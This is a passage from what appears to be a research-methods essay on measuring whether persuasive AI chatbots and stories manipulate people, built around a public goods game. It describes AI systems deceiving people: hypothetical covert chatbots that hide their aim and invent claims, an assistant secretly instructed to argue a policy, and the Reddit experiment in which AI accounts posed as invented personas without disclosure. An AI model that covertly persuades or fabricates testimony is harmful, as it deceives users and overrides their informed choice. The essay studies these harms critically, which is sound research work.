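The invented testimony is clearly the worst of the three, but the objection about scrutiny can't explain why. If absorption is the problem, all three versions are about equally bad, because Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made no reliable difference to absorption. The defenders have a better explanation, which is that invented testimony only appears to offer the reason that true testimony provides. It also gives players a false belief, which is what Noggle objects to in manipulation. A chatbot that describes its own regret after a game it never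 played would do the same.

A different problem for the defenders is that readers may not treat testimony as evidence. Even if true testimony offers a better reason than fiction, people may respond to both in the same way. Labelling a story as fact or fiction also made no consistent difference to what Green and Brock's readers believed. In one small experiment, readers who correctly remembered the label were more influenced by the "true" version on two measures, but this didn't recur in the later experiment on the boy and his dog.

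Researchers could test whether a story conveys an experience accurately by asking players to predict that experience. Before choosing, players would rate from 0 to 100 how much they would regret keeping everything. Suppose players who hear no story predict 30, but those who keep everything report 45. A story that raises the prediction to 44 has informed people, while one that raises it to 80 has misled them, even if both stories raise contributions by 2 tokens. The 45 is only a rough benchmark, because players who choose to keep everything may be less prone to regret than the rest. It should also come from players who haven't heard the story, since hearing it could increase their regret.

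### Stories written by AI

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, ran three preregistered experiments comparing stories by ChatGPT (GPT-4) with human-written stories from earlier research and campaigns. The AI stories often matched the human ones on absorption and persuasion, and generally provoked less counterarguing. The model is now several generations old, so current systems may well do better.

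Readers may have argued less because they were less wary, or because the stories gave them less to object to. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu says AI is good at consistent, logical writing, which favours the second explanation. That isn't entirely reassuring, because an invented testimony can also be consistent.

The same article reports that people rated a story poorly when told an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Other experiments with poems and short fiction have found a similar effect, though not on every measure. They mostly measured how creative or enjoyable people found the writing, which doesn't show whether the AI label made it less persuasive.

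AI labels did not significantly change how persuasive the written policy arguments tested by Gallegos and colleagues were, but readers of a story may care more whether the author knows the subject at first hand. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) suggest that an author's relevant life experience, which an AI lacks, leads readers to expect realism, and that this expectation helps draw them into the story.

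*AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) partly supports this explanation. In an experiment on debunking myths about COVID-19 vaccines, a human voice influenced attitudes more than an AI voice, particularly when the message was a story. But differences in perceived credibility didn't explain why the human voice's advantage was larger for stories, even though someone with first-hand experience ought to seem more credible.

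An AI label could therefore change how absorbed people are in a story as well as how suspicious they are. Unless the experiment tests authorship, researchers should tell every group the same thing about who wrote the story.

### Do stories make people cooperate?

There is very little evidence on whether stories change cooperation in economic games. Green and Brock measured participants' beliefs and their opinions of the characters, while Moyer-Gusé and Nabi mainly measured intentions. They also asked about behaviour two weeks later, but only 84 of the drama's viewers had had sex in that time, too few for a stable analysis. None of these experiments asked people to give up money for a group.

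The closest result with an AI is the gain of 0.32 tokens in Møller and colleagues' flood game. But that assistant gave advice instead of telling a story, and the researchers didn't measure perceived manipulation or checking. Anyone planning an experiment with stories therefore has no good estimate of the cooperation gain or side effects to expect.

Researchers who study stories use some measures that could serve as safety outcomes, but they tend to use them to make persuasion more effective. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi's students saw much less persuasive intent in the drama than in the non-narrative programme (2.75 against 6.29). Among the drama's viewers, those who saw less intent also felt less reactance. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi treat this as a strength, and advise people who design messages for resistant audiences to keep perceived intent low. That advice is easier to accept for a drama about unplanned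 pregnancy than for a chatbot that asks people to give up their own money. In a study of manipulation, low perceived intent may be a warning sign that the story's purpose was hidden.

### Adapting the measures

After a story, "Did someone try to manipulate you?" is ambiguous. Participants might think of the author, of a character who cheats other characters, or of whoever deployed the chatbot. Each question should name its target:

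- *Author*: "The author wrote this story to change how people play the game."
- *Character*: "Maria tried to manipulate the other players."
- *Deployer*: "The researchers chose this story to influence how much I contributed."

In an experiment on contributions, the deployer item matters most, along with a separate question about whether the player found that aim acceptable.

Participants may disagree about who the deployer is. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that the same AI message may seem like expertise to one person and a corporate script to another. They recommend finding out what people believe about the AI before and during the conversation. With a story, early questions could give away its purpose. A reasonable compromise is to wait until players have chosen their contribution,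 then ask an open question about who decided that they should hear this story and why.

Measures of counterarguing also need to specify what the reader is arguing against. Green and Brock had to abandon the usual method of sorting readers' thoughts into favourable and unfavourable, because comments such as "Horrifying" were hard to classify as either. Researchers could instead ask separately whether players doubted the events, disagreed with Maria's choices or rejected the story's lesson as a guide to their own contribution. Only rejecting the lesson is clearly resistance to the persuasion.

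#### Scoring what a story implies

A story may contain only two or three checkable claims, which is too few to measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. It may mainly influence beliefs it implies. Researchers can list these beliefs in advance and ask a separate group how closely each relates to the story, as Green and Brock did with 49 readers. They can then compare participants' beliefs with the facts.

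Maria's story might lead people to think that most players who keep their tokens regret it. If 35% of the earlier players who kept their tokens regretted it, and the average estimate is 40% without the story and 65% with it, then the story has made people less accurate. This measure can detect a true but unrepresentative story as well as an invented one. Researchers could also let players look up the results of earlier sessions, to see whether they check the story.

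A single questionnaire straight after the story could miss some of its influence, because some of these effects may take time to appear. In Moyer-Gusé and Nabi's experiment, the association between identifying with the characters and feeling vulnerable to an unplanned pregnancy was stronger two weeks after the story (0.26) than immediately after it (0.14). They also cite Appel and Richter (2007) as finding that the effects of fiction on beliefs increased over time.

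#### Testing scrutiny directly

Green and Brock also had readers go back through "Murder at the Mall" and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. More absorbed readers circled 4.1 passages on average, while less absorbed readers circled 10.5. The story came from a true account, so many of the circles may have been false alarms. The absorbed readers may therefore have been more accurate, even though their lower count looks like reduced scrutiny.

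A better test would plant real errors. In half the copies of Maria's story, for instance, she could receive 20 tokens and later give away 25. Researchers would then count how many readers circled that passage with and without the error. If absorption lowers scrutiny, a more absorbing version of the story should reduce circling of the incorrect passage more than circling of the correct one.

#### Separating absorption from agreement

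A player can be absorbed in Maria's story and still think she was foolish to regret keeping her tokens. Absorption therefore shouldn't count as persuasion or as evidence of manipulation. The Transportation Scale mostly separates absorption from agreement, but two of its items are about whether the events "have changed my life" and whether they are relevant to the reader's everyday life. Someone who accepts the story's lesson is more likely to agree with both. Researchers should check whether their results hold without these items.

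The order of the questions also matters. Players who have just given away 15 tokens may justify it by saying the story moved them, while those who rate their absorption first may then feel they ought to contribute. Randomizing the order would show how much difference it makes.

Absorption scores are also hard to compare across formats. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* found that the scale didn't measure the same thing for text as for video. So a higher score for a filmed Maria than for a written one would be hard to interpret.

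### Choosing comparison texts

The apparent effect of a story depends on what the comparison group reads. In Ma and Nan's review, stories were more persuasive than most alternatives, but the evidence was mixed when the alternative was statistics. An experiment on Maria's story needs at least three comparison texts.

| Comparison text | What the comparison shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
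| A story of equal length on another subject | The total effect of Maria's story | The other story may be duller or change people's mood |
| The same facts without a story | The effect of telling the facts as a story | The facts may leave out something the story implies |
| Maria's story with its purpose disclosed | How much the effect depends on hiding the purpose | Players may forget or ignore the disclosure |

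The story on another subject should be about as absorbing to readers as Maria's, because stories of similar length can differ in how absorbing they are. When Green and Brock rewrote "Murder at the Mall" so that a clown blowing bubbles gave the girl a fit of giggles, average absorption fell from 73.9 to 62.3, although the length stayed the same.

The facts-only text should explain how the game works and report that one earlier player kept everything and regretted it. If it left out the regret, the story would give players an extra piece of evidence, and researchers could mistake the effect of that evidence for the effect of storytelling.

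Suppose players contribute the following amounts on average:

| Text | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|
| Story on another subject | 10.0 |
| Same facts without a story | 11.2 |
| Maria's story | 12.0 |
| Maria's story with its purpose disclosed | 11.5 |

Maria's story has a cooperation gain of 2.0 tokens, of which the facts alone produce 1.2 and telling them as a story adds 0.8. Disclosing the story's purpose reduces the gain by 0.5. Disclosure may also weaken the facts, as it did the factual arguments of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot. To test this, a fifth group should read the facts with the same disclosure. If disclosure also lowers their contributions by 0.5 tokens, the story depends on concealment no more than the facts do.

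Telling the facts as a story might also lower contributions. In three experiments, *Strategic Storytelling* found that combining facts with a story sometimes made the facts more persuasive and sometimes less. One possible reason is that a story makes people think less about the facts, so they are less likely to notice weak facts but also less likely to appreciate strong ones. Researchers could test this by giving some players strong facts and others weak ones, with and without the story. If the story narrows the gap in contributions between players given strong facts and those given weak ones, it is making people less responsive to evidence, even if average contributions rise.

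The disclosure should be specific, such as "The researchers chose this story to encourage you to contribute more." Giving it before the story lets players listen with the purpose in mind, whereas giving it afterwards may make them feel tricked. *Reinforcement or Reactance?* (2012) raises a similar problem with dramas that end in an explicit appeal, which can clarify the message but may provoke resistance. Stories may be especially prone to this resistance. In Moyer-Gusé and Nabi's experiment, noticing persuasive intent was associated with more reactance among people who watched the drama, but not among those who watched the openly educational programme. *Narrative Advertising and Implicit Persuasion* (Glaser and Reisinger, 2019) likewise argues that consumers may see a story in an advert as an indirect attempt to persuade them, and feel that it threatens their freedom.

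Players also need to remember the disclosure. In Green and Brock's first experiment, about a third of readers couldn't correctly say whether they had read fact or fiction, although the label was in bold at the top of the first page. In the experiment on the boy and his dog, readers had to identify the label before they began and then saw the right answer. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards. Asking players a similar question about the story's purpose would make it less likely that a gain persists after disclosure only because they missed the disclosure.

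## Comparison groups, exposure and debriefing

As with stories, the apparent effect of a chatbot depends on what the comparison group does. Players who talk to the covert chatbot might contribute 2 tokens more than players who had no chatbot, 1 token more than players who read a page of facts, and no more than players who talked to the open chatbot. All three figures could be correct, because each measures the covert chatbot's effect against a different alternative.

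### What each comparison isolates

The table shows what researchers learn when a persuasive chatbot that hides its aim does better than each comparison group.

| Comparison group | What the difference shows | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | The total effect of talking to the chatbot | Arguments, attention and time spent thinking |
| Static information | The effect of conversation over reading | Tailored replies and a larger number of claims |
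| Neutral chatbot | The effect of the persuasion, apart from chatting to an AI | Sound arguments, false claims and pressure |
| Same chatbot with its aim disclosed | The effect of hiding the aim | Suspicion of false claims and suspicion of true ones |

A no-contact group is most useful when people's unaided performance matters. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes experiments in which people took a quiz while a human or an AI tried to influence their answers. In a follow-up, the researchers recruited 374 people to take the quiz with an AI persuader and 185 to take it alone.

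Static information is a tougher comparison because people can learn from it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, with 472 and 1,042 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the event. A chatbot that argued against those views reduced belief more than a fact sheet or an AI chat about an irrelevant topic did. The advantage over the fact sheet suggests that conversation adds something, though a chatbot may simply present more facts. The slant of the text matters too. The cards in the DeepMind experiments argued for one side, as the AI did, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of one-sidedness.

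Costello and colleagues had no neutral group in their experiments on conspiracy theories because people in earlier studies who chatted with an AI about something unrelated had hardly changed their beliefs. That is reasonable for a well-studied outcome, but nobody has shown that unrelated chats have as little effect on contributions in a public goods game, where ten minutes of pleasant conversation might make people more generous.

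### Seven groups for the two-chatbot example

The open and covert chatbots differ in whether they tell the truth and in whether players know their aim. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers need to test all four combinations, plus the three groups without persuasion by a chatbot. Everyone's instructions should say that players may refuse or leave without penalty, so that the effect of this reassurance isn't mistaken for an effect of the open chatbot.

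Players should each make a single decision without communicating, so that researchers can randomise individuals and put them into groups of four afterwards to calculate their earnings. Suppose the average contributions are as follows.

| Group | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 10.0 |
| Page of accurate facts | 10.9 |
| Chatbot on an unrelated subject | 10.0 |
| Accurate chatbot, aim disclosed (the open chatbot) | 12.0 |
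| Accurate chatbot, aim hidden | 12.5 |
| Inventing chatbot, aim disclosed | 11.0 |
| Inventing chatbot, aim hidden (the covert chatbot) | 12.0 |

The open and covert chatbots still tie at 12.0 tokens, but the other groups show that two differences between them cancel out. Hiding the accurate chatbot's aim increases its effect by 0.5 tokens, and replacing its accurate claims with invented ones then reduces the effect by 0.5. Disclosing the aim reduces the effect of the chatbot that invents claims by 1.0 token and that of the accurate one by only 0.5, so informed players seem to have discounted false claims more heavily than true ones.

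That last comparison is very expensive. If contributions have a standard deviation of 7.12 tokens, as in the experiment by Weber and colleagues, researchers would need about 6,400 players in each of the four persuasive groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team with less money could keep only the neutral chatbot and the two accurate ones. Comparing those three groups would show what hiding the aim adds without exposing anyone to a lie, but it wouldn't show whether players would have noticed a lie.

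### The order of the measures

A workable order for the full experiment is:

1. Consent, the rules of the game and a quiz on how earnings work.
2. The contribution the player plans to make.
3. Random assignment, any disclosure, and the chat, with a log of what the player checks and when they try to leave.
4. The real contribution, made in private.
5. The player's beliefs about what the others will give and about particular claims.
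6. An open question about what the study is for.
7. A factual question about whether refusing or leaving would have carried a penalty.
8. Questions about pressure, anger, counterarguing and, last of all, manipulation.
9. Debriefing, followed by a chance to change the contribution.

Questions about manipulation come after the contribution because reading "Did someone try to manipulate you?" warns participants to look for manipulation. The short warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested cut attitude change by about half, so asking too early could shrink the effect the researchers want to measure, most of all for the covert chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and behaviour before asking for impressions of the model, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes before asking about manipulation.

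A drawback of this order is that players who have already given tokens away may be embarrassed to admit being tricked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that they can't make causal claims about how counterarguing or anger affected attitudes, because they measured attitudes first.

Researchers should leave out the manipulation questions for some players, chosen at random. If the questions come after the first contribution, they can't affect it, but they can still affect the decision after the debriefing and anything measured a week later. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked participants whether their partner was human, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Leaving the questions out for only some players avoids this effect in that group, and comparing them with the rest measures it. If 20% of the players who answered the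 questions later take tokens back, but only 12% of the others do, the questions caused some of the withdrawals.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these groups, as in most research on AI persuasion, researchers decide that the conversation will take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the conversation has to arise naturally.

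They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The other 1,738 had an unmodified assistant. In the final survey, 632 of the people with the unmodified assistant had one conversation with a separate chatbot that argued against their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

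The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all groups. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw the assistant mention basic income. Some mentions were too balanced to count as persuasion, and only 44% of the group had the assigned side argued to them before the final survey opened.

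| Outcome | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude change (five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Felt that the AI was trying to persuade them (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Felt that the AI was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

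The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because this effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the overt conversation's effect of 0.36 lasted.

People only slightly noticed the covert persuasion or changed their minds because of it. In both columns, the rise in perceived persuasion was about four times the attitude change. On these figures, hiding the persuasion in everyday conversations didn't make it harder to notice relative to its effect, but the ratio is very rough because the covert effect is uncertain.

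The covert group was also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations on each measure. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not differ detectably from other participants'. But they were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, so a real service might have lost users that this one kept. The researchers treat these ratings as exploratory, and the two differences only just reached statistical significance.

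"Overt" in this experiment means that the chatbot argued its case directly, not that the researchers disclosed its instructions. The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 therefore isn't an estimate of how far concealment reduces persuasion. The overt conversation was also longer, more recent and entirely about basic income.

### What forced exposure can and cannot show

The average effect of a persuasive chatbot on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it moves them:

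average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed

Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues therefore estimate the effect on people who heard it by dividing 0.034 by 0.51, which gives about 0.07 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the hidden instructions affected attitudes only through those arguments.

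If rarity were the whole explanation, people who heard the argument should have moved by about 0.36, and the group average would have been about 0.18. Those who heard it moved only a fifth as far. The third of the group whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A brief aside may be a weak form of persuasion. The sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

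In an earlier test on the same platform, researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. They had secretly instructed it to defend social media's effects on mental health with some participants and to be balanced with the others. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations that week and 0.10 three weeks later, and the difference was no longer detectable after nine weeks. The subject was different and the comparison was a balanced chatbot, but the result suggests that a chatbot with a hidden aim can be quite persuasive once people discuss the subject with it at length.

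Forced exposure is a good way to compare chatbots and to find out whether people notice lies or check claims. It can't show how many people would start a conversation with such a chatbot or stay in it.

Researchers can add a group that is free to ignore the chatbot. If 30% of the players in this group open the chat and each contribute 2 more tokens as a result, the average gain across the group is 0.6 tokens. Researchers should also average harm across the whole group, since a chatbot that angers half its users does less damage overall if few people talk to it.

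The small covert effect offers only limited reassurance about AI companies. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave the models mild instructions and didn't train them to be more persuasive, and their participants knew they were in a study. Even an effect this small could matter in a close election. But they also picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect even smaller effects on polarised issues.

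### Threats to the comparison

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but several things can make them differ afterwards for the wrong reasons.

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is not a serious problem in online experiments. They add that their chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories without much increasing people's willingness to post in support of them, which is hard to explain if participants were just trying to please the researchers. The argument is less convincing for questions about manipulation, because a participant who has read a disclosure can guess the expected answer more easily than one who hasn't. To see how much guessing matters, researchers could tell one randomly assigned group that they expect contributions to rise and another that they expect them to fall, then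 compare the two.

Unequal dropout can produce an apparent effect when there is none. Suppose 100 players would contribute 10 tokens on average, with ten of them contributing nothing. If a pushy chatbot drives those ten away, the remaining 90 average 11.1 tokens, and the chatbot appears to have raised contributions by 1.1 without persuading anyone. Researchers should count everyone from the moment the groups begin to differ. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 6.3% of the group without a label dropped out from that stage onwards, compared with 8.2% of those who saw the AI label and 8.1% of those who also saw the intent disclosure. These differences could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Velez and colleagues had a response rate of 81% in every group. Because equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people left, they also tested whether the groups had lost different kinds of people,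 and found no sign that they had.

A chatbot may also behave differently if it is told which group a participant is in. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't give their chatbot that information, and they also checked the transcripts. They found no detectable difference between groups in the length of the chatbot's opening message or of its messages in general. But participants who have read the disclosure might reveal their group by writing something like "I know you've been told to persuade me", and the chatbot might become more candid in response. Blocking such messages would make the conversation unnatural, so it is better to count them and treat the chatbot's response as part of the effect of disclosure.

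Models don't always follow their instructions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it didn't try to persuade in 14.8% of conversations, and those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it. A chatbot limited to accurate claims may therefore look less persuasive partly because it sometimes argues against the position it was assigned. Researchers should report how often this happens but keep those conversations in the main analysis, because dropping them would undo the random assignment.

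Participants can also use AI to write their responses. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a detection program flagged 92 people, or 6.1%, as having used it for at least part of what they wrote. The share rose from 0.7% of those who wrote fewer than 50 words to 18.7% of those who wrote more than 200. Excluding the flagged participants changed the estimated effect of the intent disclosure only from −6.8 to −7.2 points. AI use could matter much more for measures based on what people write, since an objection written by a language model is weak evidence of whether the participant felt free to object. Costello and colleagues disabled pasting in the chat, which makes it harder to submit AI-written text, but participants can still retype it.

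### Persuading people who never agreed to take part

Many of these problems disappear if participants don't know they are in an experiment. They can't guess the hypothesis, and nobody is paying them to have the conversation. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment this way on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers' AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments there between November 2024 and March 2025 without saying that an AI had written them. For some comments, other models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them, and found that the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession,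 an ethnicity or a personal experience, in 42.9% of them. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April 2025. In a statement quoted by Retraction Watch, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They defended the study by saying that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible".

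Most of the response was hostile. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. Ho (2025) reports that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers' preliminary paper was nevertheless taken down.

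Forum users had asked for counterarguments, which is the strongest part of the researchers' defence, but they had asked other people, and part of what they got was the testimony of an invented rape victim. According to iAfrica, the researchers wrote in their draft that users "never raised concerns" that an AI had written the comments. The lack of concerns shows how well the concealment worked and can't substitute for consent.

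The claim that the study needed this much secrecy is also doubtful. Disclosing each comment as AI-written would have changed the effect, but the researchers could have asked the moderators first. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand. Velez and colleagues later studied eight weeks of covert persuasion with people who had signed up for a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information. That design is somewhat less realistic, since paid volunteers on a research platform aren't strangers arguing on a forum. The loss seems acceptable, especially since the harm on Reddit extended beyond the people who got replies. Gilbert asked at the time whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

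### Consent to possible deception

Researchers who tell participants nothing about a chatbot's aim take away their chance to refuse. But full disclosure changes the effect under study, as happened when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants their chatbot's instructions.

The usual compromise is to ask people to accept the possibility of deception without telling them whether or how it will happen. Costello and colleagues told participants in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, and they didn't hide that the conversation partner was an AI. Participants who dislike the idea can decline, and those who accept know roughly what they are risking.

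Such a statement is a mild warning. Every group reads it, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but the results describe people who are slightly warier than usual. The statement may also reduce the influence of a chatbot that makes things up more than that of an accurate one. Researchers could check this by randomly varying how prominent the statement is, as long as every version is clear enough for people to make a real choice.

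General consent doesn't justify every kind of harm. In the public goods game, the covert chatbot's lies cost players money. Researchers can refund the 0.6 tokens that players lose on each token they contribute, so a player who contributed 12 would receive another 7.2. They would have to announce the refund after players decide how much to contribute, because players who expected it would have no reason to keep any tokens.

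Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what happened. If the angriest people withdraw, the chatbot that deceived them will look better than it was, so researchers should report the number of withdrawals in each group.

### Debriefing and correction

A debriefing tells participants what the researchers concealed and corrects anything false. A paragraph at the end of a survey may not be enough. Only 79% of the people to whom Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed the chatbot's instructions remembered the disclosure at the end. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and a written explanation, then required them to take a comprehension quiz. A quiz can test whether people understood that the charities and supplements were invented, but not whether the chatbot's arguments still influence them.

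Costello and colleagues debriefed participants whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, then asked them to rate their belief again. In the debriefing, participants first read that the chatbot might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and which rebutted the false claims one by one.

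In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points, and the debriefing then lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than when they arrived. In the second, the debriefing lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below the starting level.

These are good results, but a debriefing that overshoots is also a form of persuasion. Here the overshoot was beneficial, since automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. On a question such as whether to raise a tax, a correction that left people 6 points more opposed than before would replace one unrequested influence with another. Participants also gave their final rating straight after the correction, so it can't show whether the false claims regained some influence later.

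Participants who leave a study early can miss the debriefing. Twenty of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants finished the chat but left before submitting the questions that followed. The exit button should therefore take people to a short debriefing, and researchers should send one to anyone who closes the window instead.

To find out in a follow-up survey whether a false belief lasts a month, researchers would have to leave it uncorrected for that long. They can avoid this by studying persistence only in groups whose chatbot told the truth and correcting everyone else immediately.

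### Do people endorse the change once they know how it happened?

Debriefing also lets researchers measure *endorsement after debriefing*. People endorse a change in their view if they keep the new view, and are content with how they came to it, after learning what the chatbot was instructed to do and which of its claims were false. If influence is objectionable because it depends on people not understanding it, a change that persists once they fully understand the influence is much less worrying.

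In the public goods game, researchers could let players revise their contributions after the debriefing, before anyone is paid. Suppose the average contributions are as follows.

| Chatbot | Before debriefing | After debriefing | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| Open | 12.0 | 11.7 | 85% |
| Covert | 12.0 | 10.2 | 10% |

The open chatbot's players learn almost nothing new from the debriefing, so their drop of 0.3 tokens indicates how much people change their answers just because someone asks them to think again. The drop is 1.8 tokens for the covert chatbot's players, and the additional 1.5 is a reasonable estimate of how much of the gain depended on lies and concealment.

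Costello and colleagues' experiments come closest to real evidence, and their results fit the pattern that a good measure of endorsement should produce. None of the average rise in belief remained after people learned that the chatbot had misled them. In the fourth experiment, people whose chatbot had argued *against* a conspiracy theory also had a corrective conversation, but the fall in their belief persisted.

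However, their debriefing both told participants that the AI had misled them and gave them detailed counterarguments. A skilled rebuttal might have changed their minds even if the original persuasion had been honest. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly give people only the disclosure, only the rebuttal, both or neither, measure their belief, and then give everyone whatever they had missed. The disclosure-only group would show whether people endorse the change in their belief when nobody is arguing them out of it.

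Even then, people may keep a false belief because they do not want to admit a mistake, or because they have forgotten which claims supported it. They may also drop a well-supported belief out of annoyance or suspicion, as some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's informed participants may have done. A change in belief can therefore fail this test even if it did not rest on falsehoods.

Researchers should ask people separately whether they keep the view and whether they accept how they came to hold it, because the answers can differ. A player might be glad to have contributed and leave all 12 tokens in the fund, but still object to having been lied to.

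## Preregistering benefits and harms together

An experiment on the open chatbot could find that players contribute more but also feel slightly more manipulated. Researchers who haven't decided in advance how to treat such a result can easily report the gain as a finding and dismiss the harm as noise. They should therefore preregister both the benefit they expect and each *safety outcome*, an outcome they measure to check whether the intervention did harm.

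### A non-significant rise is not proof of no rise

Suppose 100 players talk to the open chatbot and 100 to a neutral one. They rate perceived manipulation from 1 to 7, and the averages are 2.8 and 2.5. If the standard deviation is 1.7, as it was for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's manipulation item, the difference is not significant (p = 0.21), but the open chatbot may still have made players feel more manipulated. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.77, so the true effect could be a small decrease, or an increase larger than the 0.62 points that the intent disclosure caused in their experiment. If non-significant results counted as evidence of safety, researchers could make almost any chatbot look safe by testing it on very few people.

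This mistake is common. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* examined articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. It estimates that 81% of the articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have treated it as no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that anger "did not rise" after the intent disclosure, although they had set no margin for anger. Their data support only the weaker claim that any rise was probably below about 0.25 points.

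### Which claim needs which test

To show that a harm is small, researchers must first set the limit below which they will count it as small, called the *margin*. The main claims and tests below use a margin of 0.4 points for perceived manipulation.

| Claim about the chatbot | Test | What the confidence interval must do |
|---|---|---|
| It raised contributions | Superiority | The 95% interval lies above 0 |
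| It did not raise perceived manipulation by 0.4 points or more | Non-inferiority | The top of the 90% interval lies below 0.4 |
| It changed perceived manipulation by less than 0.4 points in either direction | Equivalence | The whole 90% interval lies between −0.4 and 0.4 |
| It raised contributions by more than 1 token | Minimum effect | The 95% interval lies above 1 |

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof. Researchers start by assuming that the harm is at least as large as the margin, and calculate

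*z* = (observed difference − margin) / standard error

The chatbot passes if *z* is below −1.645, which would happen at most 5% of the time if the true harm were that large. In the example with 100 players per group, *z* is (0.3 − 0.4) / 0.24, or about −0.4, so the chatbot fails. The study is inconclusive because it neither establishes a rise nor rules out one larger than the margin.

An equivalence test does this twice, against 0.4 and against −0.4, so researchers call it "two one-sided tests". Each test allows a 5% error at one end, so together they match a 90% interval. For outcomes where a high score is good, such as *d′*, the non-inferiority margin goes on the low side.

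Rauchfleisch and Jungherr needed an equivalence test because they wanted to know whether the AI label made a difference large enough to matter in either direction. A safety claim usually needs only a non-inferiority test, since nobody would object if the open chatbot made players feel less manipulated. The claim that the open and covert chatbots raise contributions equally also needs an equivalence test, which would take about 1,100 players per group with a margin of 1 token.

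A chatbot can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority in medical trials, point out that a large trial can find a new treatment both "non-inferior" and "inferior". With 1,000 players per group and an observed rise of 0.2 points in perceived manipulation, the 90% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.33. Researchers should then report both that perceived manipulation rose and that the rise was smaller than the margin.

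### A real statistical plan

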